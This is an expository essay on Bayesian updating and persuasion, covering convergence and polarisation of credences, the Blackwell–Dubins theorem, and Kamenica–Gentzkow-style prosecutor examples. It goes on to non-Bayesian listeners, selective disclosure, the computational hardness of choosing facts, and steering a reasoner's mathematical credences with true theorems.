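| 5 | 0.780 | 0.997 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.9999 | 0 |

Ten recoveries multiply the odds by 1,024. The doubter's odds go from 1/9 to about 114, and the enthusiast's go from 9 to 9,216. The enthusiast's odds are always 81 times the doubter's, so in that sense their initial disagreement never disappears. But the difference between their credences falls from 0.8 to less than 0.01, because both are now above 0.99.

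They converge because they agree about how strongly each recovery supports the medicine. People who disagree about this can move further apart when they learn the same thing. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts and an election in which each of two parties has two possible candidates. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. They then learn who won each party's primary. The more pessimistic expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and its rival its stronger one, so he lowers his credence to 1/3. The other expert thinks the first party has picked the strongest of all four candidates, so she raises hers to 2/3.

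Neither expert has made a mistake or started with an extreme prior. Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence moves two people's credences apart in this way exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the other. A well-known 1979 experiment found that people with opposing views on the death penalty disagreed more strongly after reading the same conflicting studies. Some psychologists concluded that no reasonable way of learning could produce this result. The election example shows that one can, although the people in the experiment may still have reasoned badly.

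### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The American mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under one condition, people should eventually agree even if they disagree about how to interpret the evidence. Suppose a gambler and an engineer watch the same endless series of coin tosses. The condition is that the gambler gives a credence of 0 to everything that the engineer gives a credence of 0. The gambler must then be certain that the largest difference between their credences on any question about the rest of the series will shrink towards 0.

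QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* calls this condition absolute continuity and notes that if it also holds in the other direction, both people must expect to agree. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the theorem as saying that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree if they share enough data.

The condition can hold in only one direction. Suppose the gambler is certain that the coin is fair, while the engineer thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The gambler rules out everything the engineer rules out, so he is certain that she will come to agree with him. She thinks there is an even chance that the coin is biased, in which case she will become almost certain of the bias while he continues to give heads a probability of 1/2.

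The condition also requires more than agreement about which finite series of tosses are possible. Suppose a second gambler is certain that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Both gamblers give some probability to every finite series, so neither will ever see anything he had ruled out. But the first is certain that half the tosses will be heads in the long run, and the second gives this a credence of 0. They will keep disagreeing about the probability of heads on the next toss, however many tosses they see.

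Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires people to meet this condition. There is no special prior whose zeros everyone ought to share, and people who consider infinitely many possibilities may be unable to avoid zeros. They also discuss the philosopher John Earman's suggestion that a shared set of zeros might help to define a scientific community. If so, members of the same community would meet the condition, but only by definition.

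Even when the condition holds, agreement may take a long time. If each recovery had multiplied the odds by 1.01 instead of 2, the doubter would have needed 442 recoveries to get from 0.1 to 0.9. With a lower prior or weaker evidence it would take longer, and the theorem gives no upper limit on how long agreement takes.

The convergence result also applies only to people who see the same evidence. Suppose two jurors both start with a credence of 0.2 in guilt. If one sees three matching fibres and the other sees three that don't match, their credences become about 0.87 and 0.0007. More evidence of the same kinds would move them even further apart. Similarly, in the model by Weatherall and colleagues, the policy makers whom a propagandist misled saw a different selection of results from the one the scientists saw.

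Finally, the theorem describes what people must expect, and their expectations can be wrong. The gambler is certain that the engineer will come to agree with him, but if the coin is biased, she won't. The philosopher Clark Glymour made the same complaint about a related theorem, which he said shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will.

### Why expected credence equals current credence

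A Bayesian who expects to learn something cannot expect it to move her credence, on average, in either direction. The juror in the original fibre example started with a credence of 0.2 in guilt, and her credence after the test also averaged 0.2. To see why, imagine a thousand trials that fit her prior. The defendant is guilty in 200 of them and innocent in 800. A match has probability 0.9 if he is guilty and 0.3 if he is innocent, so the trials divide as follows:

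| | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Credence in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 180 | 240 | 420 | 180/420 = 3/7 |
| No match | 20 | 560 | 580 | 20/580 = 1/29 |

The test sorts the 200 guilty defendants into two groups without adding or removing any. If she averages her two possible credences, weighted by group size, she gets (180 + 20)/1,000, or 0.2 again.

The general proof has the same structure. Write P(H) for her credence in a claim H, and E for the evidence that she might receive. Her expected credence after finding out whether E is true is

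P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The first product equals P(H and E) and the second equals P(H and not E), by the definition of conditional credence. These add up to P(H) because E is either true or false whenever H is true.

If a match would raise a juror's credence in guilt, the absence of a match must therefore lower it. Suppose she also takes the absence of a match as evidence of guilt, because a guilty man would have changed his coat. If both results would make her more confident, she should already be more confident before the test.

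She can still think her credence is more likely to rise than fall. Suppose her credence in guilt is 0.9 and she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the next witness will raise it to 0.96. To keep the average at 0.9, she must think there is a 10 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.36. People who are confident and right will usually see evidence that makes them slightly more confident, but they must allow for a small chance that their confidence will fall sharply.

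The rule also applies to a long trial. Before each exhibit, her expected credence after seeing it equals her current credence, so her expected credence after a hundred exhibits is still her starting credence. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. If she knows how the prosecutor chooses his exhibits and takes this into account, he can change how widely her credence may vary, and even exploit that variation, but he cannot change its average as calculated from her own probabilities. In this sense she is immune to persuasion on average.

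Someone whose credence differs from the average she expects it to have later will make bets she expects to lose. Suppose a juror's credence in guilt is 0.2 but she expects it to average 0.3 tomorrow, and a ticket pays $100 if the defendant is guilty. By her own credences, she should be willing to sell the ticket for $20 today and buy it back tomorrow for an average of $30. She would expect to lose $10 without learning anything she hadn't already allowed for.

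The rule applies only if she expects to learn by conditioning and to remember what she learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who is sure that she is eating spaghetti for dinner and equally sure that in a year she will have forgotten it. She can expect her credence to fall, but this gives her no reason to lower it now. If she knew that someone would give her a drug tomorrow that made her believe in ghosts, she should not start believing in them today.

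Immunity on average also depends on whose probabilities one uses. A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty gives a match a probability of 0.9, not the juror's 0.42. He expects her credence after the test to be

0.9 × 3/7 + 0.1 × 1/29 ≈ 0.39

He can therefore expect an honest test to raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.39. A defence lawyer who knows that the defendant is innocent expects the same test to lower it to about 0.15. The juror doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty, so she weights the first figure by 0.2 and the second by 0.8. The average credence she expects to have after the test is therefore still 0.2.

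These better-informed persuaders expect to move her towards the truth, but others can expect to mislead her. Suppose the prosecutor knows that the defendant is innocent, and that the defendant's coat is so common that a match has probability 0.6. The juror thinks that a match would have probability 0.3 if the defendant were innocent. By the prosecutor's probabilities, her credence in guilt after the test will average about 0.27. He can therefore expect to make her more confident that an innocent man is guilty by ordering a genuine test and truthfully reporting the result, whatever it is.

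## Persuaders who choose what the listener sees

A prosecutor who knows no more about the defendant than the judge does cannot expect to change her average credence in guilt. He may still be able to change how often she convicts, because her verdict depends on whether her credence reaches a threshold. Economists call the study of such cases Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, so the term covers verdicts and purchases as well as the beliefs behind them.

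### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses a judge and a prosecutor as its main example. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if her credence is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and he chooses which tests to order and which questions to ask the experts. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the results in full.

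If he orders nothing, she acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that always produces a "guilty" report when the defendant is guilty, and produces one with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. For 1,000 defendants, the results are as follows:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Credence in guilt |
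|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" report | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0.5 |
| "Innocent" report | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The judge convicts 600 people, although she knows that only 300 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her credence in guilt is 0.5 for the 60% of defendants she convicts and 0 for the other 40%, so her average credence is still 0.3. Her average credence is therefore immune to persuasion, but the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would produce.

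He cannot do better than this. If she convicts a fraction q of defendants, her credence in guilt is at least 0.5 in each case, so her average credence across all defendants is at least 0.5q. Since that average is 0.3, q is at most 0.6. He reaches this limit because she is certain of innocence whenever she acquits and only just willing to convict whenever she convicts. If she had any doubt about the people she acquits, or more confidence about the people she convicts, she would convict fewer defendants.

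Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that Bayes' rule puts no other limit on the persuader. For any spread of credences that averages to the prior, some investigation would produce it. Real prosecutors have fewer tests to choose from, but a listener who relies on Bayes' rule alone is immune only on average.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's conduct changes abruptly when her credence in guilt reaches 0.5. If she instead set a fine of $1,000 multiplied by her credence, the average fine would be $300 whatever investigation he ordered. If she multiplied $1,000 by the square of her credence, he would want a perfect investigation, which would raise the average fine from $90 to $300. If she used the square root, he would order no investigation, because the fine would then be about $548 every time.

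The investigation leaves the judge no worse off. Without it, she could acquit everyone and be right about the 700 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about 300 guilty defendants and 400 innocent ones, which is also 700. She now convicts 300 innocent people instead of acquitting 300 guilty ones, and she considers these mistakes equally bad. In general, accurate information with a known source cannot make her expect to do worse, since she could ignore it. But the prosecutor has designed the investigation so that the judge gains nothing from it either.

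A judge who thought wrongful convictions much worse might require a credence of 0.9 to convict. The prosecutor could then get at most 333 convictions (0.3/0.9 of the defendants), and only 33 of those convicted would be innocent. Robertson finds that the prosecutor benefits even when the judge is extremely loss-averse, weighing losses much more heavily than equal gains, as long as he does not underestimate her loss aversion. For example, if he designed his investigation to raise her credence to 0.8 but she required 0.9, she would acquit everyone.

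### Making agreement costly

A listener can also make herself more demanding on purpose. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) considers a regulator who must decide whether to keep an industry's tax break. The tax break is worth keeping only if the firms would otherwise move abroad, and she puts the probability of that at 0.3. The lobbyists commission a report and choose its method but not its findings. If a right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, she is in the same position as the judge. Out of 1,000 such cases, she keeps the tax break in 600 and decides correctly in 700.

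Now suppose that before the lobbyists choose a method, she publicly promises to end the tax break. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 0.6, she will keep the tax break only if her credence that the firms would leave is at least 0.8. The lobbyists need a more accurate report to persuade her, and she makes the right decision in 925 cases. But she also breaks her promise 375 times, for a total penalty of 225, so she ends up as well off as before. Tsakas and colleagues prove that any fixed penalty cancels out in this way, as long as persuasion remains possible. She gains only if keeping the promise also brings her some benefit, however small.

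An uncertain cost works better. Suppose the regulator asks for a legal opinion that will arrive after the lobbyists have commissioned their report. There is an even chance that the lawyers will advise against the tax break, and ignoring that advice would cost her 1. The old report would persuade her in 600 cases, but only if the opinion is favourable, so the lobbyists can expect 300 successes from it. A perfectly accurate report also gives them 300, because it persuades her whenever the firms really would leave, whatever the lawyers advise. Tsakas and colleagues assume that the lobbyists choose the accurate report when both would succeed equally often. The regulator could make it the better choice for them by making an unfavourable opinion slightly more likely.

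| Cost of keeping the tax break | Times she keeps it | Right decisions | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Always 0.6 | 375 | 925 | 225 | 700 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 300 | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| 0 half the time, otherwise random from 0 to 1 | 300 | 1,000 | 75 | 925 |

The last row shows the best she can do using costs alone. She is no harder to convince in the ordinary sense, since the same evidence would still give her the same credence. But she has changed what she will do at each credence, so the lobbyists give her better evidence. This works only if the lobbyists believe the costs are real and she doesn't set them too high. If keeping the tax break always cost her more than 1, she would end it even if she were certain the firms would leave, and the lobbyists would have no reason to tell her anything useful.

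### Persuaders who can hide results

The lobbyists and the prosecutor had to report whatever they found. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) removes this requirement. The persuader runs tests in private and shows the listener whichever results he likes. He can't forge a result, but the listener doesn't know how many tests he was able to run.

In their example, a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buys it only if she comes to think there is at least a 3/4 chance that it is good. A seller who had to report everything could persuade her two-thirds of the time by using a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes with probability 1/3.

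Suppose the seller can hide results, and that he can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on. If he kept the same test and showed the buyer a pass whenever he got one, bad products would produce a pass too often, and she would stop buying. So he chooses a harder test, which a bad product passes with probability only 1/5. If she knew he had run it only once, a pass would raise her credence to 5/6. But he may have repeated the test and hidden the failures, so a bad product gives him at least one pass to show with probability 1/3, and a pass raises her credence only to 3/4. She therefore buys two-thirds of the time, as before.

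Arieli and Stewart prove that the persuader can do as well as he could with full commitment if he can always run at least one test and the listener has some response that would punish him for departing from the plan. In the example, she can refuse to buy if he shows her any other kind of test. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, but the theorem does not guarantee that every seller and buyer will reach it.

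A persuader may lose influence if he can forge results. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) discusses a central bank that either follows its official procedure or, with some probability, issues whatever message the country's leader wants. The firm reading the message cannot tell which happened.

The same problem could arise in the prosecutor's laboratory. Suppose he can dictate its report a quarter of the time, without the judge knowing when. He would always dictate "guilty", but he could make the official procedure more accurate to compensate, and the judge would still convict 60 per cent of defendants. If he could dictate more than 3/7 of the reports, even a perfectly accurate official procedure would leave her credence below 0.5 after a "guilty" report. She would then acquit everyone, so her distrust would protect innocent defendants but also free all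 the guilty ones.

### Learning from the fact of being told

The buyer learned less from a pass than the test alone would have justified, because she considered how the seller came to show it to her. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the website Read the Sequences, gives a general rule. A listener should condition on both what the speaker said and how he chose what to say.

Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and the two are equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses landed heads. The listener's credence that the coin favours heads should depend on how he chose those tosses:

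| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| He picked those three tosses in advance and reported how they landed | 8 | 0.89 |
| He named three heads at random, as he would whenever there were at least three | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| He named every toss that landed heads | 1/16 | 0.06 |

In the last case he has also told her, without saying so, that the other seven tosses landed tails.

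The Monty Hall problem, which the essay also discusses, has the same structure. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens the second door to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the prize is behind the third door with probability 2/3. If he opens the second door whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the right one, she should keep the first door.

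A listener who knows how a persuader chooses what to tell her can be much harder to mislead with selected truths. If she doesn't know his method, she can assign probabilities to the methods he might be using, but working out what each would lead him to say may take more calculation than she can manage.

The essay also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument only because the speaker selected it. A speaker's partisanship matters most to someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side. Someone who knows the subject well has usually considered the evidence for her own side already, so when an opponent gives her a new fact, she has no reason to assume that undiscovered facts in her favour would cancel it out.

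### Silence as bad news

A suspicious listener can sometimes make a persuader reveal everything he knows. The economist Paul Milgrom showed this in 1981 for a salesman who can withhold information about a product but cannot lie about it. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose an inspector gives every restaurant in a town a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, and all five grades are equally common. Owners can display or hide their certificates but can't forge them. Customers know all this and will pay more for a higher expected grade.

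1. If every owner hid the certificate, customers would expect the average grade, 3. Owners with a 4 or a 5 would do better to display theirs.
2. A missing certificate would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Owners with a 3 would therefore display theirs.
3. Only grades 1 and 2 would remain hidden, with an average of 1.5, so owners with a 2 would display theirs.
4. Customers would now take a missing certificate to mean a grade of 1, and they would be right.

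The same reasoning applies to a prosecutor who has tested ten fibres and could show the jury every result. If he shows only one match, a juror who knows this should conclude that the other nine fibres did not match. With the probabilities from the earlier fibre example, her credence in guilt would fall from 0.2 to about one in 50 million. He would do better to show every match he has.

Unravelling can stop early if some persuaders have nothing to reveal. Suppose the inspector has visited only half of the restaurants, and customers can't tell which. Owners with a 1 or a 2 can now pretend that he never came. Customers then expect a restaurant without a certificate to be about a 2.6, because most of these are uninspected and average 3. An owner with a 2 is better off hiding it, while an owner with a 3 still displays it.

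It can also stop if disclosure is expensive. If displaying a certificate costs an owner the equivalent of 0.7 of a grade, owners with a 2 won't do it, because they would gain only half a grade by separating themselves from those with a 1. It also fails if customers never wonder why a certificate is missing. They then assume that the restaurant is average, so the worst owners profit from hiding their grades.

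The listener also has to know what the persuader wants her to believe. Customers can take a missing certificate as bad news because every owner wants a high grade. If some owners wanted to look worse than they were, perhaps to lower the price of a lease, a missing certificate might just as easily show a 5. The law sometimes forbids the inference, as when American courts tell jurors not to treat a defendant's decision not to testify as evidence of guilt.

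Even when unravelling works perfectly, it reveals only what the persuader already knows. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example gets his extra convictions by ordering an investigation that won't distinguish 300 innocent people from the guilty. He tells the judge the full result, so she has no reason to suspect he is hiding anything. To get a better investigation, she would have to change his incentives, as the regulator did with the lobbyists.

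### Listeners who depart from Bayes' rule

These results assume a very capable listener. In a survey of formal models of persuasion, Little (2023) considers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. Experiments have repeatedly found that people give too little weight to their priors or to new evidence. Whether this makes them easier to persuade depends on which error they make and how many times the persuader can speak.

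Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, uses a rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β both equal 1. A listener whose α is below 1 neglects the base rate, giving her old odds too little weight. A listener whose β is above 1 overreacts to new evidence, and one whose β is below 1 underreacts.

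The table gives the prosecutor's best conviction rates against five judges. Each judge starts with a credence of 0.3 in guilt and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor may send either a single report or as many as he likes.

| How the judge updates | One report | Many reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 60% | 60% |
| Squares every likelihood ratio (β = 2) | 76% | 76% |
| Takes the square root of her old odds (α = 1/2) | 76% | As close to 100% as he likes |
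| Moves halfway from her old credence to the Bayesian one | 43% | More than 43%, at most 72% |
| Uses Bayes' rule but treats copies as independent reports | 60% | As close to 100% as he likes |

The prosecutor can use reports that contain no information to persuade the judge who takes the square root of her old odds. She starts with odds of guilt of 3/7, or 0.43. An empty report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should change nothing, but she takes the square root anyway and her odds rise to 0.65. A second empty report raises them to 0.81 and a third to 0.90. As her odds approach 1, the prosecutor needs less real evidence to get a conviction. With two empty reports and one real one, he can get 93 per cent of defendants convicted, and with four empty ones, 98 per cent.

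Kobayashi proves that, in the judge's situation, two reports are better for the prosecutor than one whenever α is between 0 and 1, for any prior below 1/2 and any positive β. If α is 1 or more, a second report gives the prosecutor no advantage. Kobayashi notes that conviction rates near 100 per cent seem unnatural in some settings, and suggests limiting the number of reports or using a different rule. Real judges would presumably notice eventually that the reports were uninformative.

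More generally, Kobayashi shows that a persuader has nothing to gain or lose by dividing his information, whatever decision the listener faces, if and only if the listener's updating is divisible. Updating is divisible when the listener reaches the same credence whether she hears two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. The theorem applies to rules that change credences continuously, never distort two different Bayesian credences into the same one, and never rule out a possibility that Bayes' rule leaves open. It also requires that the listener's credence after conclusive evidence not depend on her starting credence.

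Bayes' rule is divisible, and so is Grether's rule when α is 1. But divisibility protects a listener only against persuaders who exploit the timing of evidence. The judge who squares every likelihood ratio has a divisible rule, yet the prosecutor can still get 76 per cent of defendants convicted with one report, compared with 60 per cent when the judge follows Bayes' rule.

The judge who moves only halfway is harder to persuade with a single report. To raise her credence from 0.3 to 0.5, a report must justify a credence of 0.7, which the prosecutor can arrange for only 3/7 of defendants (43 per cent). But she is vulnerable to repeated reports because she never becomes certain. Even proof that a defendant is innocent leaves her credence in guilt at 0.15. The prosecutor can then order a series of highly accurate tests and hope that several in a row wrongly indicate guilt.

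Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study listeners of this kind, who never rule anything out but would accept any conclusion if they saw evidence for it often enough. Azrieli and Das consider decisions between two options where the persuader always wants the same one and the listener initially prefers the other. A series of reports beats the best single report in every such decision exactly when the listener's rule meets a certain condition. For a question with two possible answers, the condition is that no investigation could be certain to raise her credence, or certain to lower it. The halfway rule meets this condition.

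Even a long series of reports can't make her convict every time. If the defendant is innocent, her average credence in guilt can't rise above her starting point of 0.3, so it can reach 0.5 with probability at most 0.6. Even if she convicts every guilty defendant, the overall conviction rate is therefore at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 per cent. In Azrieli and Das's example, which starts at 0.25, the figures are 33 per cent for one report and at most 62.5 per cent for a series. They do not work out the best series, which they call a difficult problem.

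The halfway judge also lacks immunity on average over a series of reports. Suppose her credence in guilt is 0.5 and the prosecutor proves the truth to her. If the defendant is innocent, her credence falls to 0.25 and the prosecutor stops. If the defendant is guilty, her credence rises to 0.75, and the prosecutor proves it again, raising it to 0.875. The average of 0.25 and 0.875 is about 0.56, so the prosecutor has moved her towards guilt on average by repeating the proof only when it supports guilt.

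The last judge in the table treats each copy of a report as independent evidence. Azrieli and Das report that, according to Levy and others (2022), a persuader can give someone with this habit almost any beliefs he wants. Suppose the prosecutor orders a very weak test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 98 per cent of innocent ones. One "guilty" result hardly changes the judge's credence. But if he sends her 42 copies of it under different letterheads, she multiplies the odds of guilt by 1/0.98 for each copy, and they rise from 3/7 to just over 1. She then convicts every guilty defendant and 98 per cent of the innocent ones. The policy makers whom Weatherall and colleagues modelled sometimes counted the same result twice, which is a milder form of this habit.

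Following Bayes' rule does not always give the best protection, however. Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang (2022) studied persuasion by a single report when listeners distort the Bayesian answer in a systematic way. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that de Clippel and Zhang found that no two different rules of this kind can be ranked across all persuasion problems, provided that the distortions are reversible. For example, the judge who takes the square root of her old odds is easier to persuade than a Bayesian judge when both start at 0.3 and convict at 0.5. But if both started at 0.7 and convicted at 0.65, an empty report would be enough for the Bayesian judge, while the other's credence would fall to 0.60 and she would need real evidence.

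Cheng, Shen and their co-authors also had language models act as the court in trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Without instructions on how to update, large models roughly followed Bayes' rule, and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect on them. Smaller models were less consistent.

### Offering an interpretation

A persuader may offer only a new interpretation of facts the listener already knows. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam analysed this in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). In their model, the listener adopts the persuader's interpretation if it makes the known facts more probable than her own interpretation did, then updates her beliefs as though she had held it from the start.

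Suppose a juror's credence that a defendant is guilty of murder is 0.2, and everyone knows that his phone was off on the night of the crime. She thinks he would have switched it off with probability 0.25 whether he was guilty or innocent, so this fact has not affected her credence. The prosecutor suggests that a murderer would certainly have switched off his phone, and that an innocent man would have done so with probability only 0.1. The fact then has a probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28, compared with 0.25 on her interpretation. She adopts the prosecutor's interpretation because it fits the fact better, and her credence rises to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

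She insists on a good fit, which limits how far he can move her. Under any interpretation, her new credence is 0.2 times the probability of the fact given guilt, divided by the overall probability of the fact. The probability given guilt cannot exceed 1, and she rejects any interpretation that makes the overall probability less than 0.25, so her credence cannot rise above 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. If she had thought the phone 90 per cent likely to be off anyway, the limit would have been about 0.22. Her immunity is therefore bounded, and it is strongest when the facts didn't surprise her.

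The protection disappears as the facts accumulate. If she knows ten details about the night, and each had an independent probability of 0.25 on her view, the probability of that exact combination was about one in a million. The prosecutor can then easily find a story that fits better and makes guilt almost certain. So a listener who knows more facts may be easier to persuade in this way, because she has more to explain.

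A Bayesian juror would have given the prosecutor's interpretation some credence before she considered the phone. If that credence was 0.01, the interpretation's slightly better fit with the evidence would hardly raise it, and her credence in guilt would end at about 0.206 instead of 0.71. But people rarely think of every interpretation in advance. A juror can partly correct for this by asking whether the prosecutor could have told an equally good story if the phone had been on.

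She should not reject every interpretation offered after the fact. Einstein also gave a new account of old data when he used general relativity to explain a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. But unlike the prosecutor, who could have adjusted his story about the phone, Einstein could not have adjusted his theory to fit whatever the orbit turned out to be.

### How hard it is to choose the facts

The persuader also has to find a selection of facts, or an interpretation, that will work. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats this as a computational problem. Given a list of facts, the listener's credences, a claim and a threshold, the task is to determine whether revealing some of the facts would raise her credence in the claim to the threshold. Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete, like the search for a short prompt that Yu and colleagues studied, so a selection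 that works is easy to check but can be very hard to find.

Each fact can change the significance of the others, so the persuader can't judge them one at a time. A prosecutor with thirty facts can choose from over a billion selections, and a fact that helps the case in one may hurt it in another.

Wojtowicz's printed proof contains a mistake. One step assumes that if no element belongs to every set in a collection, then no two of the sets overlap. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} are a counterexample. The theorem is still true, and a different argument proves it. In this argument, each fact rules out several innocent explanations and one way in which the defendant could be guilty, while one innocent explanation is consistent with every fact. With suitable probabilities, the prosecutor can reach the threshold only by ruling out all the other innocent explanations with few enough facts. Deciding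 whether this is possible is the set-cover problem, which computer scientists have known to be NP-complete since 1972.

The result gives listeners little protection because it concerns the hardest cases, and many real ones are easy. In Wojtowicz's example, a persuader has many measurements and wants the listener to believe that their average is high, so he only has to show her the largest ones. Even in a hard case, a persuader may find a good selection by luck, experience or a search method that usually works.

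The difficulty of finding a persuasive selection of facts can even make a listener more vulnerable. She can easily confirm that the selection she is given supports the persuader's claim, but finding the one that would best support the opposite claim is as hard for her as the persuader's task was for him. Wojtowicz suggests that this helps to explain why people can be persuaded even when all the relevant information is public, and why law and advertising employ so many skilled people. A juror who hears only from the prosecutor has to construct the defence's case herself, whereas with a competent defence lawyer she only has to check it.

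Wojtowicz's listener also takes the facts she hears at face value. A listener who asked why the persuader chose those facts would draw different conclusions from them, so the theorem does not establish how hard it would be to persuade her.

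## Steering a reasoner with true theorems

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers on the theory of reasoning, showed that a persuader can move a listener's credence in an open mathematical question up or down as far as he likes by choosing which true theorems to tell her. Unlike evidence about a defendant, these theorems follow from axioms she already accepts. Demski published the result on an internet forum, not in a journal. The main proof is short enough for readers to check, but some of the later work is only a sketch.

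### Uncertainty about mathematics

Someone who doesn't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 could find out by calculating, whereas she would have to look at a hidden coin to learn how it landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. If it is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a listener who obeys them completely must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

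No computer program could have credences like that. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theorem is a sentence that the axioms prove, and a refutable sentence is one whose negation they prove. Suppose somebody had written a separator, a program that always halts, answers "yes" to every theorem and answers "no" to every refutable sentence. She could then write a contrary program that works as follows:

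1. It asks the separator about the sentence "The contrary program prints 0."
2. If the answer is "yes", it prints 1. If the answer is "no", it prints 0.

Arithmetic can prove what the contrary program prints, because a proof can reproduce its run step by step. If the separator returns "yes", the program prints 1, so the sentence is refutable. If the separator returns "no", the program prints 0, so the sentence is a theorem. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the separator is wrong either way, so there can't be one.

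A program that gave every theorem a credence of 1 and every refutable sentence a credence of 0 would be a separator. Any reasoner whose credences are computable must therefore be unsure or mistaken about some of mathematics.

She can still be propositionally coherent, which means that her credences fit the logical meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". For example, her credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and she never gives "A and B" more credence than A. A program can check whether a finite list of sentences is propositionally consistent by trying every way of labelling its basic sentences true or false.

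When a reasoner learns that somebody has proved a theorem, she can condition on it, as a juror conditions on a fibre match. If the theorem is "A implies B", she rules out A being true while B is false. This makes A less probable unless she was already sure that B would be true if A were. The axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite sets, implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who find that hard to believe may reasonably become less confident in the axiom when they learn of the proof.

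*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes mathematicians as keeping a network of confidences, in which proving a consequence of a claim raises their confidence in the claim and disproving one lowers it. This is a sensible way to reason about open questions, but a persuader can exploit it.

### Halving the odds

Let x be a sentence that the listener has not yet seen anyone prove or refute, and to which she gives a credence between 0 and 1. The simplest proof, which is mainly Garrabrant's, makes three assumptions about her:

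- A program can compute her credences.
- Her credences are propositionally coherent.
- She gives no theorem a credence of 0.

The persuader begins by finding a theorem t to which she gives a probability of at most 1/2 if x is true. There must be one. Suppose instead that she gave every theorem a probability above 1/2 given x. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so she would give every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2 given x. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing these probabilities and comparing them with 1/2. But no program can do that. (If a program can only approximate her credences, the same argument works with any limit slightly above 1/2.)

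He then announces "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one. Suppose her credence in x is 0.5, and she gives t a probability of exactly 1/2 if x is true. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the announcement removes 250:

| | Before | After learning "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| x true, t true | 250 | 250 |
| x true, t false | 250 | 0 |
| x false | 500 | 500 |
| Credence in x | 0.5 | 250/750, or about 0.33 |

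The announcement rules out half of the possibilities in which x is true and none of those in which x is false, since "x implies t" is true whenever x is false. In general, the likelihood ratio is the probability of t given x, which is at most 1/2, so the odds of x fall by at least half.

Her new credences also satisfy the three assumptions, so he can find another theorem and do it again. If each theorem exactly halves the odds, ten theorems reduce the odds of x from 1 to 1/1,024, so her credence in x falls from 0.5 to about 0.001.

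To raise her credence in x, he uses the same method on the negation of x. He finds a theorem t to which she gives a probability of at most 1/2 if x is false, and announces "if x is false, then t". This at least doubles her odds for x. Ten doublings bring her credence back to 0.5, and another ten raise it to about 0.999. He can continue in either direction unless her credence reaches exactly 0 or 1.

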